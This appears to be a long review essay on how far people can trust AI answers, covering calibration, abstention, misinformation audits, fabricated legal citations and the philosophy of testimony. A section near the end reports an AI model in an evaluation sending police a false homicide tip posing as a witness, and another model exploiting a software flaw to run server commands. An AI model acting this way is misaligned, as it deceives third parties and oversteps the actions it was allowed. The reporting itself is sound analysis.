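| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and inventions, and trust was lower when the reasoning contained them. Most people missed omissions, which were also the most common error in reasoning that six AI models produced without tampering. Some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating, so overlooking it was not necessarily careless.

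People who overlooked an error rated the flawed reasoning 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust on average, almost the same as intact reasoning. Those who spotted one gave average ratings of 3.30 and 1.99. Agreeing with a verdict may make people read less carefully, but noticing an error may also make them agree less, and the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment may also overstate how well people notice errors in daily life, because the question about errors came before the ratings and made everyone think about them.

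A confident tone made readers less critical. They reported an error 50% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "might" and 41% of the time when it used words such as "definitely". Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. These averages seem to include reasoning that contained no errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

Asking another model to check the reasoning has a similar weakness. The six models caught between 70% and 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. A checker prompted to look for missing steps caught 90% of the omissions, but it also reported errors in half of the intact explanations.

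### A welcome conclusion for unwelcome reasons

People can also reject an adviser's reasons because they don't share its values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows the replies for someone who values caring for others more than achievement. It also shows each adviser's share of choices across all participants and dilemmas.

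| What the adviser matched | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Values only | Stay at home | Not overextending yourself protects the friendship | 40% |

When the recommendation matched the participant's values, the reasons for it made no detectable difference. The most popular adviser made the opposite recommendation but appealed to something the participant cared about. This is surprising because, in the experiments on sycophancy, people trusted an approving reply more than a critical one. People may welcome a different view of a hypothetical dilemma more than criticism of their conduct in a real quarrel.

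However, the researchers inferred the "matching" decision from a questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. Someone who values her friends might still have preferred to stay at home, and then the supposedly unwelcome recommendation was the one she wanted. The reasons that didn't match appealed to a value the participant ranked lower, but they weren't faulty, so the study can't show whether people notice bad logic behind a conclusion they like.

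Participants' preference for the dissenting adviser also faded when they considered using the same advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. All these choices were hypothetical.

### The calibration gap

People who struggle to judge an AI's reasons might do better with a plain statement of how likely its answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Mark Steyvers and his co-authors, examines what people now use in place of such a statement. The paper defines the calibration gap as the difference between a model's confidence in an answer and its readers' confidence in the same answer.

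For multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants read the model's explanation, without seeing either confidence number, and estimated the chance that its answer was correct.

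The researchers measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by comparing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one had the higher confidence. Random guessing would score 50%. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while the readers' estimates scored 59% to 60%.

Readers relied on the wording and length of the explanations. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step. They also varied the length from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

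Steyvers and colleagues suggest that model training may be partly responsible. People who compare answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to write them. Another possibility is that once a model has chosen an answer, it generates the text that best fits it, which makes the explanation sound more certain than the model's own probabilities justify.

The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its probability. They kept only the ratings from the second experiment in which a low probability came with "I am not sure" and a high one with "I am sure". Readers' confidence now matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not answer more questions correctly themselves.

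The reason is that doubting an answer doesn't supply a better one. Suppose a reader knows nothing about a question with four options and would otherwise guess. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, each of the other three has an average probability of (1 − *p*)/3. She should therefore keep the model's answer whenever:

*p* > (1 − *p*)/3, which means *p* > 25%

An answer with a 40% chance of being right is better than a guess among the alternatives, which would be right 20% of the time. When participants across the multiple-choice experiments replaced the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. An honest statement of low confidence is much more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague, which these participants were not supposed to do.

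Wording that matches a model's probabilities also repeats any errors in them. The models here date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but the models tested in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) were still overconfident on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

A developer can also have the AI withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot would get 80 of 100 questions right, and it withholds 12 of its 20 wrong answers along with 8 right ones. It then gives 80 answers, of which 72, or 90%, are right. If a user would have accepted half of the original 20 wrong answers, she would have made ten mistakes by following the chatbot. Now she could accept every answer it gives and make only eight, although she would have to deal with the other 20 questions herself.

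Withholding AI advice when it is unlikely to help works only if people still listen to the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They told one group that the AI would advise on every decision, and another that it would do so only when its input was likely to help. For two of the middle decisions, the second group saw only the words "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers compared how often people in each group changed their answer to match the AI's recommendation.

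The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Of the 455 participants in the analysis, the researchers classed the 115 who rated their own skills highest as experts. They accepted 53.3% of the advice from the selective AI, compared with 38.2% from the AI that always advised. The other participants accepted slightly less from the selective AI (68.1%, compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

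Constant advice seems to have tired the experts. When their own first answer was poor, experts with the constant adviser initially accepted its suggestion 57% of the time, but later only 41%. Experts with the selective adviser went from 61% to 67%. The selective group also rated the task as less mentally demanding, and the researchers think this explains their higher acceptance. But they estimate that the lower demand raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained. Another reason may be that the constant adviser filled the two gaps by recommending a different option even to people who had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that such disagreements made experts less likely to accept advice, but with so few experts they could easily have missed a modest effect.

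The experiment can't show whether abstention reduces overreliance, because all the advice was sound and the AI withheld it at random. If a real system withholds advice when its confidence is low, users might assume that it has checked the advice it does give, and so be less likely to catch the remaining errors.

### Answering separately

Explanations, hedges and abstentions all leave the user to decide which advice to accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure that removes this decision by giving no advice. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

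The researchers simulated this using people's unaided answers from earlier studies, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The ten datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal reoffending. The procedure did better than giving people advice in all ten, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

It also beat advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in two and lost in three. Overall, explanations did not clearly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. For dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, explained advice was no better than plain advice, while answering separately raised accuracy by 3 points. The 16 comparisons aren't wholly independent of the earlier evidence, since half of them used Bansal's beer and book reviews.

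The procedure prevents overreliance in the strict sense because people can't defer to an answer they haven't seen, but that is not why it was more accurate. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer in the roughly one-third of cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

| When person and AI disagreed | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
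| The person received the AI's answer as advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person broke the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt in the larger number of disagreements where it was right. A tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was right in a disagreement, which happened in 21% of all cases, tiebreaking was 37 points more accurate than advice, adding 7.8 points to overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, in 13% of cases, tiebreaking was 33 points less accurate, subtracting 4.3 points overall. Tiebreaking therefore let through more of the AI's errors than advice did, but was more accurate overall because it made much better use of the AI's correct answers.

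If a person is right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is:

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. With *h* and *m* both at 80%, the result is 89.6%, the same as for a majority of three independent advisers. But in a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time. The formula then gives about 69%, far worse than using the AI alone, because the tiebreaker is right only about half the time. The three cases where the procedure did worse than explained advice all came from that study.

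It also needs extra people. A second person had to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the people who received advice worked alone. Some of the improvement may come from the second person's knowledge, so a fairer test would give the advised group a second opinion too. A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for breaking ties, but somebody using a chatbot at home usually has no one to ask.

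All ten datasets involved a choice between two answers, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous. Two people can't easily vote on a travel plan or a page of legal advice. The first person also needs an answer of her own. The office manager asked about her notice period because she didn't know it, so a guess made beforehand would have been a poor check on the chatbot.

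## Errors of deployed systems and how far they travel

How much explanations and second opinions matter depends on how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use and what happens to their errors afterwards. Auditors can measure error rates on particular kinds of question, but tracking where the errors go is much harder because most chatbot conversations are private.

### Propaganda in chatbots and search results

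In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, found that chatbots challenged foreign propaganda more reliably than search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines, three of which showed AI summaries above their links.

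One story blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic monastery. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise.

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". The chatbots' answers counted as debunkings about three-quarters of the time.

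The comparison with search counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they covered.

Both standards were lenient. A search page could pass because of a single good link that a hurried user would never open. A chatbot's answer could avoid being rated a complete failure if it included a caveat, even a late one. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

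The failure rate for summaries also depends on whether one divides by the number of questions or the number of summaries. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions. If it had shown 12 summaries and 7 had failed, the failure rate would have been 58% of summaries but 23% of questions.

Google objected that such questions are rare. That is a good reason not to treat the results as an everyday error rate, but it matters less when comparing the products, because they all faced the same questions.

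NPR tested only English. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, had tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. They counted non-responses as failures, so we can't conclude that more than half of the answers were false.

Earlier NewsGuard tests in English gave worse results than NPR's. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported that ten chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in response to 32% of prompts. The chatbots may have improved since then, but the tests also used different stories, prompts and scoring.

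After NPR shared the failed questions, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Companies can make central repairs like these only after someone notices the problem.

### Problems in answers about the news

Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI answers about the news in mid-2025. The journalists, from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their findings appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run with the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.

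Many of the problems concerned sources rather than facts. EBU and BBC researchers found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The Sofia Globe's *AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* reports that 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% figure is a better guide to how often a reader might learn something false. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 81% of answers had at least a minor problem.

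One assistant raised the average considerably. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged:

(4 × 45% − 76%) / 3 ≈ 35%

The audit did not apply the same criteria to articles by people, so it can't show whether readers would have been better informed without the assistants. The broadcasters also compete with AI companies for audiences and were pressing regulators to act, which gave them a reason to be strict.

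The audit partly repeated a BBC study published in February 2025, in which 51% of the assistants' answers had significant problems, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the audit. Developers have since replaced many of the models, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for today's assistants. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

An audit can also count individual claims instead of whole answers. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims simply lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. If unsupported claims occur independently, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one is:

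P(at least one) = 1 − (8/9)^*n*

This gives 45% for an answer with five claims and 69% for one with ten. A chatbot that writes longer answers will therefore do worse in an audit of whole answers, even if each of its claims is just as reliable.

### How often models guess

Leading models differ enormously in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm reported these results in October and November 2026:

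| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate":

guessing rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly, so it measures what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. It doesn't measure how much the model knows or how often it was wrong across all the questions.

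Suppose two models each face 100 questions. The first answers 70 correctly, guesses wrongly on 18 and declines 12. It guesses on 18 of the 30 questions it doesn't answer correctly, a guessing rate of 60%, and 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second answers 20 correctly, guesses wrongly on 8 and declines 72. Its guessing rate is only 8/80, or 10%, but 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. A user has more reason to doubt an answer from the second model, despite its lower guessing rate.

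A low rate can mean little on its own. In an earlier 2026 listing by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined most questions it couldn't answer. The highest accuracy was 67%, from Claude Fable 5.1.

In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores even though the models were no worse. The change should have affected the guessing rate much less, because that rate is based only on the questions a model missed.

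These audits use different denominators, so nobody should rank products by comparing a percentage from one with a percentage from another.

| Finding | What the auditors counted | What they divided it by |
|---|---|---|
| NPR: about three-quarters | Answers that debunked a false story | All 180 chatbot answers |
| EBU and BBC: 45% | Answers with a significant problem | All the answers judged |
| Washington University: one in nine | Claims that the cited sources didn't support | Individual claims in Google's summaries |
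| Artificial Analysis: 4% to 59% | Wrong answers | Questions not answered correctly |

None of them weights each question by how often people ask it. If a chatbot is wrong on 30% of obscure questions and 1% of common ones, and 10% of its users' questions are obscure, its error rate in everyday use is 3.9%.

### Whether AI-made falsehoods spread faster

The best-known evidence on how falsehoods spread concerns people more than machines. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (*The Spread of True and False News Online*, 2018) followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Users were 70% more likely to repost false stories than true ones. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so the researchers attributed the difference to human choices.

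Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, compared AI-made misinformation with other misinformation in 91,452 misleading posts on X, formerly Twitter. Users had flagged the posts through Community Notes, a system for adding corrections. The AI-made posts were more likely to go viral, although they tended to come from smaller accounts. They were also more often entertaining and positive in tone, and slightly less believable and slightly less harmful.

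These differences make it hard to attribute the extra reach to AI. A funny fake picture may spread because it is funny, and people may repost it without believing it. A fairer test would compare posts that make the same claim in the same format and come from accounts of similar size.

The way posts entered the sample could also create a difference where none exists. Suppose there are 10,000 misleading posts of each kind, of which 100 go viral. Users flag every viral post, but only 10% of the obscure AI-made posts and 20% of the other obscure ones, perhaps because AI fakes are harder to recognise. The flagged posts would then look like this:

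| | AI-made | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Viral posts flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Obscure posts flagged | 990 | 1,980 |
| Viral share of flagged posts | 9.2% | 4.8% |

The AI-made posts appear almost twice as likely to go viral, although the two kinds spread equally well. The numbers are invented, and the bias could instead make AI-made posts appear less likely to go viral if users are quicker to flag obscure AI fakes.

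AI may do more to increase the number of false stories than to help each one spread. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that began using AI tools. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

This evidence therefore does not support the claim that machines' errors spread faster than people's. Viral AI content is often a picture or story that somebody made on purpose, whereas a chatbot's mistake about a notice period is an accident in a private conversation. The experiments on persuasion show that people often accept what a chatbot tells them, but not whether they repeat it. A chatbot can also give a million people the same wrong answer, and a study of reposts would miss it if none of them shared it.

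### Errors that become sources

A false claim lasts longer if a chatbot finds it in a source that looks reliable. In June 2025, newspapers including *The Telegraph* in Britain carried the false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The cargo airline Cargolux denied it, saying its tracking data showed that no flight had entered Iranian airspace. According to NewsGuard, chatbots repeated the claim as fact after this correction was available, spreading an error made by people to a new audience.

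Propagandists exploit the same weakness. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network aimed to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly. In NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots, a third of the responses repeated the network's arguments. Some propagandists now use AI to write their articles, so one AI system can cite text that another produced.

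Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that this works best where little reliable material competes with the falsehood. Morgan Wack, the lead researcher on the Russian website, told NPR that his team had also found more inaccurate answers when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. But Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

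An error in training data can be hard to remove. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A Weird Phrase Is Plaguing Scientific Papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to papers from the 1950s, in which scanning software had apparently joined words from neighbouring columns. When the researchers gave GPT-3 passages from the original papers, it continued them with the term, which GPT-2 had not done. Newer models still produced it, and it had appeared in 22 papers. AI may not be responsible for all of those uses, because some probably came from a mistranslation from Persian, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look very similar.

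Researchers also worry that models will get worse overall as AI-written text fills the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on their predecessors' output in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. Rare material disappeared first, and the later models' output became more and more distorted.

Much depends on whether developers keep the original human data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked this out for a simple statistical model. If *E* is the error of the first generation and each generation learns only from the one before, then:

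error after *n* generations = *n* × *E*

If each generation's output is added to all the earlier data instead, then:

error after *n* generations ≤ *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < 1.65 × *E*

After ten generations, the error is 10*E* in the first case and at most 1.55*E* in the second. The second result is reassuring about overall quality, but individual false claims can survive in a growing collection of text just as true ones can.

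### Six court cases that never happened

Chatbots can also invent sources. *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked 636 references in short papers that ChatGPT wrote. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and the newer GPT-4 invented 18%. Models that can search the web can look up references instead of inventing them, but an author still has to open each source to be sure.

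*Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit over an injury on a flight, shows how court decisions invented by an AI system can enter an official record and then be detected. On 1 March 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a document citing decisions that one of them had found with ChatGPT. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of those decisions.

The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce the decisions. They submitted text that ChatGPT had generated, so the first invention led to others. The lawyer had also tried to check whether one of the cases was real by asking ChatGPT, the same system that had invented it, and received the answer that the case was real and could be found in the standard legal databases.

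On 22 June, the judge found that six of the cases were fake. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He stressed that the lawyers had kept defending the cases after the court questioned them.

The airline's lawyers noticed the problem within two weeks, although the correction took almost four months. They had a strong reason to check and could do so in minutes using a database. A reader of a scientific paper can check a reference the same way but usually has much less reason to. Many more fake citations have since reached courts around the world, and lists of them include only those that somebody caught.

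### When agents pass on mistakes

An AI agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions, may act on an error before any person reads it. If several agents work in sequence, each one can also mistake another's error for an established fact. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error and nobody corrects any. The chance that a task of 20 steps ends without one is:

0.98^20 ≈ 67%

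If a check after each step caught half of the errors, this would rise to about 82%. The check's mistakes have to be independent of the mistakes it is meant to catch, though, and models often make the same mistakes.

How much a faulty agent lowers a team's performance also depends on how the agents are organised. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put faulty agents into small teams working on tasks such as programming and translation. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent supervised two others that could also talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% under two other arrangements. Because the researchers planted the faults, the results don't show how often working agents mislead each other.

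### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information to the police.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms.

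The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives enough dates to follow the error to its correction:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model sends the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

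The tip did no known damage to an investigation, because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police centre that vets tips. But the spam marking also kept the police from learning about the tip until Anthropic told them, so they couldn't warn the company that its test had gone wrong. The police called the whole delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

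One success is weak evidence of how well the filter works. The reason the tip was marked as spam isn't in the public accounts, and a more detailed tip might have got through. Investigators could then have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist. The police objected particularly that the tip was falsely presented as coming from a person with knowledge of the murder. When a real person sends a false tip, the police can at least question that person about it.

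Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and others, including one in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. The company said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". It has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident its monitoring can catch such behaviour. That prevents a repeat in those tests, but other agents working on the open web can still fill in forms.

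Anthropic disclosed this error itself, and the police could confirm it from their own records. If a company never looks for such cases, or finds them and keeps quiet, outsiders may never learn of them. More reports of misbehaving agents could therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that companies are monitoring them better.

### Who believed the error

An audit counts wrong answers, but not how many people believed them. The office manager might read "thirty days", suspect it is too short and check the contract. Another user might believe the same answer and never act on it. Social media data have a similar gap, since a repost doesn't always show belief. A person can repost a false story to make fun of it.

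Observation also cannot show what people would have believed without the AI. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a false news story and 100 come away believing it. If 150 of them would have believed it after using a search engine instead, the chatbot prevented a net 50 false beliefs, even though its logs contain 100 harmful conversations. If they would otherwise never have heard of the story, the chatbot added 100 false beliefs.

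NPR's comparison with search engines helps answer the question, because people might have used a search engine instead of a chatbot. But it compares only what the products displayed, and people choose which links to open and how much of an answer to read. To measure the difference in belief, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot, a search engine or neither, and ask them some weeks later what they think is true.

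## What record or explanation would justify trust

How people respond to an AI's answers is a different question from how they ought to respond. Suppose the office manager has never tested her chatbot on contracts and has no specific reason to distrust it. Philosophers call learning from what other people say testimony. They have long debated whether someone in her position may believe a person without independent reasons to think that person reliable.

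### Believing by default

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that, for reductionists, a hearer needs positive reasons to think testimony reliable to be justified in believing it. These reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony themselves, and she must also have no good reason to think the claim false. Elizabeth Fricker asks for reasons that concern this speaker on this occasion, such as a friend's history of being right about similar things. Without such a requirement, people could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger simply because they knew nothing about him.

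C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge defend a right to believe what others say by default. Coady argues that hardly anyone could show that testimony is generally reliable without relying on testimony. A hearer may need Bill's word to check Alice's, and Carly's to check Bill's. Burge holds that people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. For example, a tourist who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing his directions, although she knows almost nothing about him.

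Coady's objection does not apply to Fricker's requirement, because a hearer can check one friend without checking everyone. But the requirement seems to rule out three-year-olds learning from their parents, so Fricker exempted young children.

Taken literally, Burge's principle covers chatbots too, since their answers are intelligible and read like statements of fact. But the usual grounds for trusting by default fit chatbots less well. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid based this default on human nature, since he thought people were disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when someone is not to be trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a standard assertion as the expression of a full belief. A person who asserts what he doesn't believe is insincere, and others can hold him to account. It is doubtful that a chatbot can be sincere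 or insincere, and nobody can hold it to account for a mistake. In the persuasion experiments, users were also poor at sensing when to be suspicious.

A thought experiment by Jennifer Lackey is closer to the chatbot's case. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, containing a report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, yet believing it seems irrational. A new chatbot user is better off than the finder, because she knows that a company built the system to answer questions and that many people find it useful. But these are reasons to think the source reliable, as Fricker requires, so her trust does not rest on a default right to believe what she is told.

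One can therefore trust people by default and still ask for reasons to trust a machine. Whoever configures a chatbot can also instruct it to mislead, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists a speaker's ability to deceive among the grounds for requiring reasons. But those reasons should be allowed to rest on other people's word, or the manager could never use a published test of the chatbot's accuracy. It seems enough that she has grounds to trust the people who ran the test.

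### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001) left this dispute open in *Experts*, because a default right to believe doesn't help when two experts contradict each other. The manager would be in that position if her colleague said ninety days and the chatbot said thirty. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

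A novice can rarely assess an expert's arguments directly, because the premises are as technical as the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign of knowledge, and cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so their manner is no evidence of knowledge. But they can put the evidence in a form a novice can check, which Goldman's experts often can't. If the chatbot quotes the notice clause, the manager can compare it with the contract.

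Agreement from others is useful only under a condition that Goldman derived from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose adviser X makes a claim and adviser Y agrees. In terms of odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false):

new odds = old odds × P(X claims it | true) / P(X claims it | false) × P(Y agrees with X | true) / P(Y agrees with X | false)

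If Y is a blind follower, Y agrees with X whether or not the claim is true, so the last fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples repeat everything he believes. A thousand disciples provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each is as reliable as he is.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the manager starts with no idea of the answer. If one chatbot says "yes", she can be 80% sure. If the second also says "yes" and its errors are independent of the first's, she can be 94% sure. But if the second agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, she can be only 83% sure. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the lower figure is probably more realistic. A web page that confirms the answer may not be independent either, because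 the chatbot may have drawn on that page, or the page's author may have used a chatbot.

Goldman's third kind of evidence includes credentials. A law degree is useful evidence about a person partly because human skills tend to go together, so someone who passed the exams can probably also read a lease. A model's exam score doesn't support the same inference, because skills that go together in people may not go together in a model.

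A novice can often find out about interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A chatbot gains nothing from a particular answer about notice periods, which is an advantage over the supplier's lawyer. But its developer profits when flattery brings users back. Companies that test their own models also have much the same conflict of interest as drug companies that sponsor reports on their own drugs.

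Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. He argued that a novice can judge past answers in a field she doesn't understand because some questions are hard to answer now but easy to answer later. Ordinary people can't work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a novice can check whether an air conditioner works after a repair. This kind of evidence is unusually easy to collect for an AI, because testers can give a model thousands of questions with known answers, more than any human expert would agree to answer.

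*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, questions whether novices can reliably move from doubt to a better justified judgement, and proposes giving up on the problem. That is too pessimistic for many everyday questions to a chatbot, because the user can check the answer without choosing between experts, as when a manager who asks about a contract opens the contract itself.

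### What a clean record proves

Suppose a chatbot is wrong on a share *e* of questions. The chance that it answers *n* of them without an error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly set an upper bound on *e* at the value where a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Checked answers, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
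|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The longest error-free record in the experiments on track records was four right answers. After a record like that, the manager still can't rule out an error rate of one half, which is what coin flips would achieve on yes-or-no questions. Goldman pointed out that luck is a much poorer explanation when a question has countless possible answers, so four correct answers to open questions do rule out blind guessing. But the source might still know the answer only half the time.

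A single error raises the number of answers needed from 299 to 473 to bring the upper bound on the error rate below 1%.

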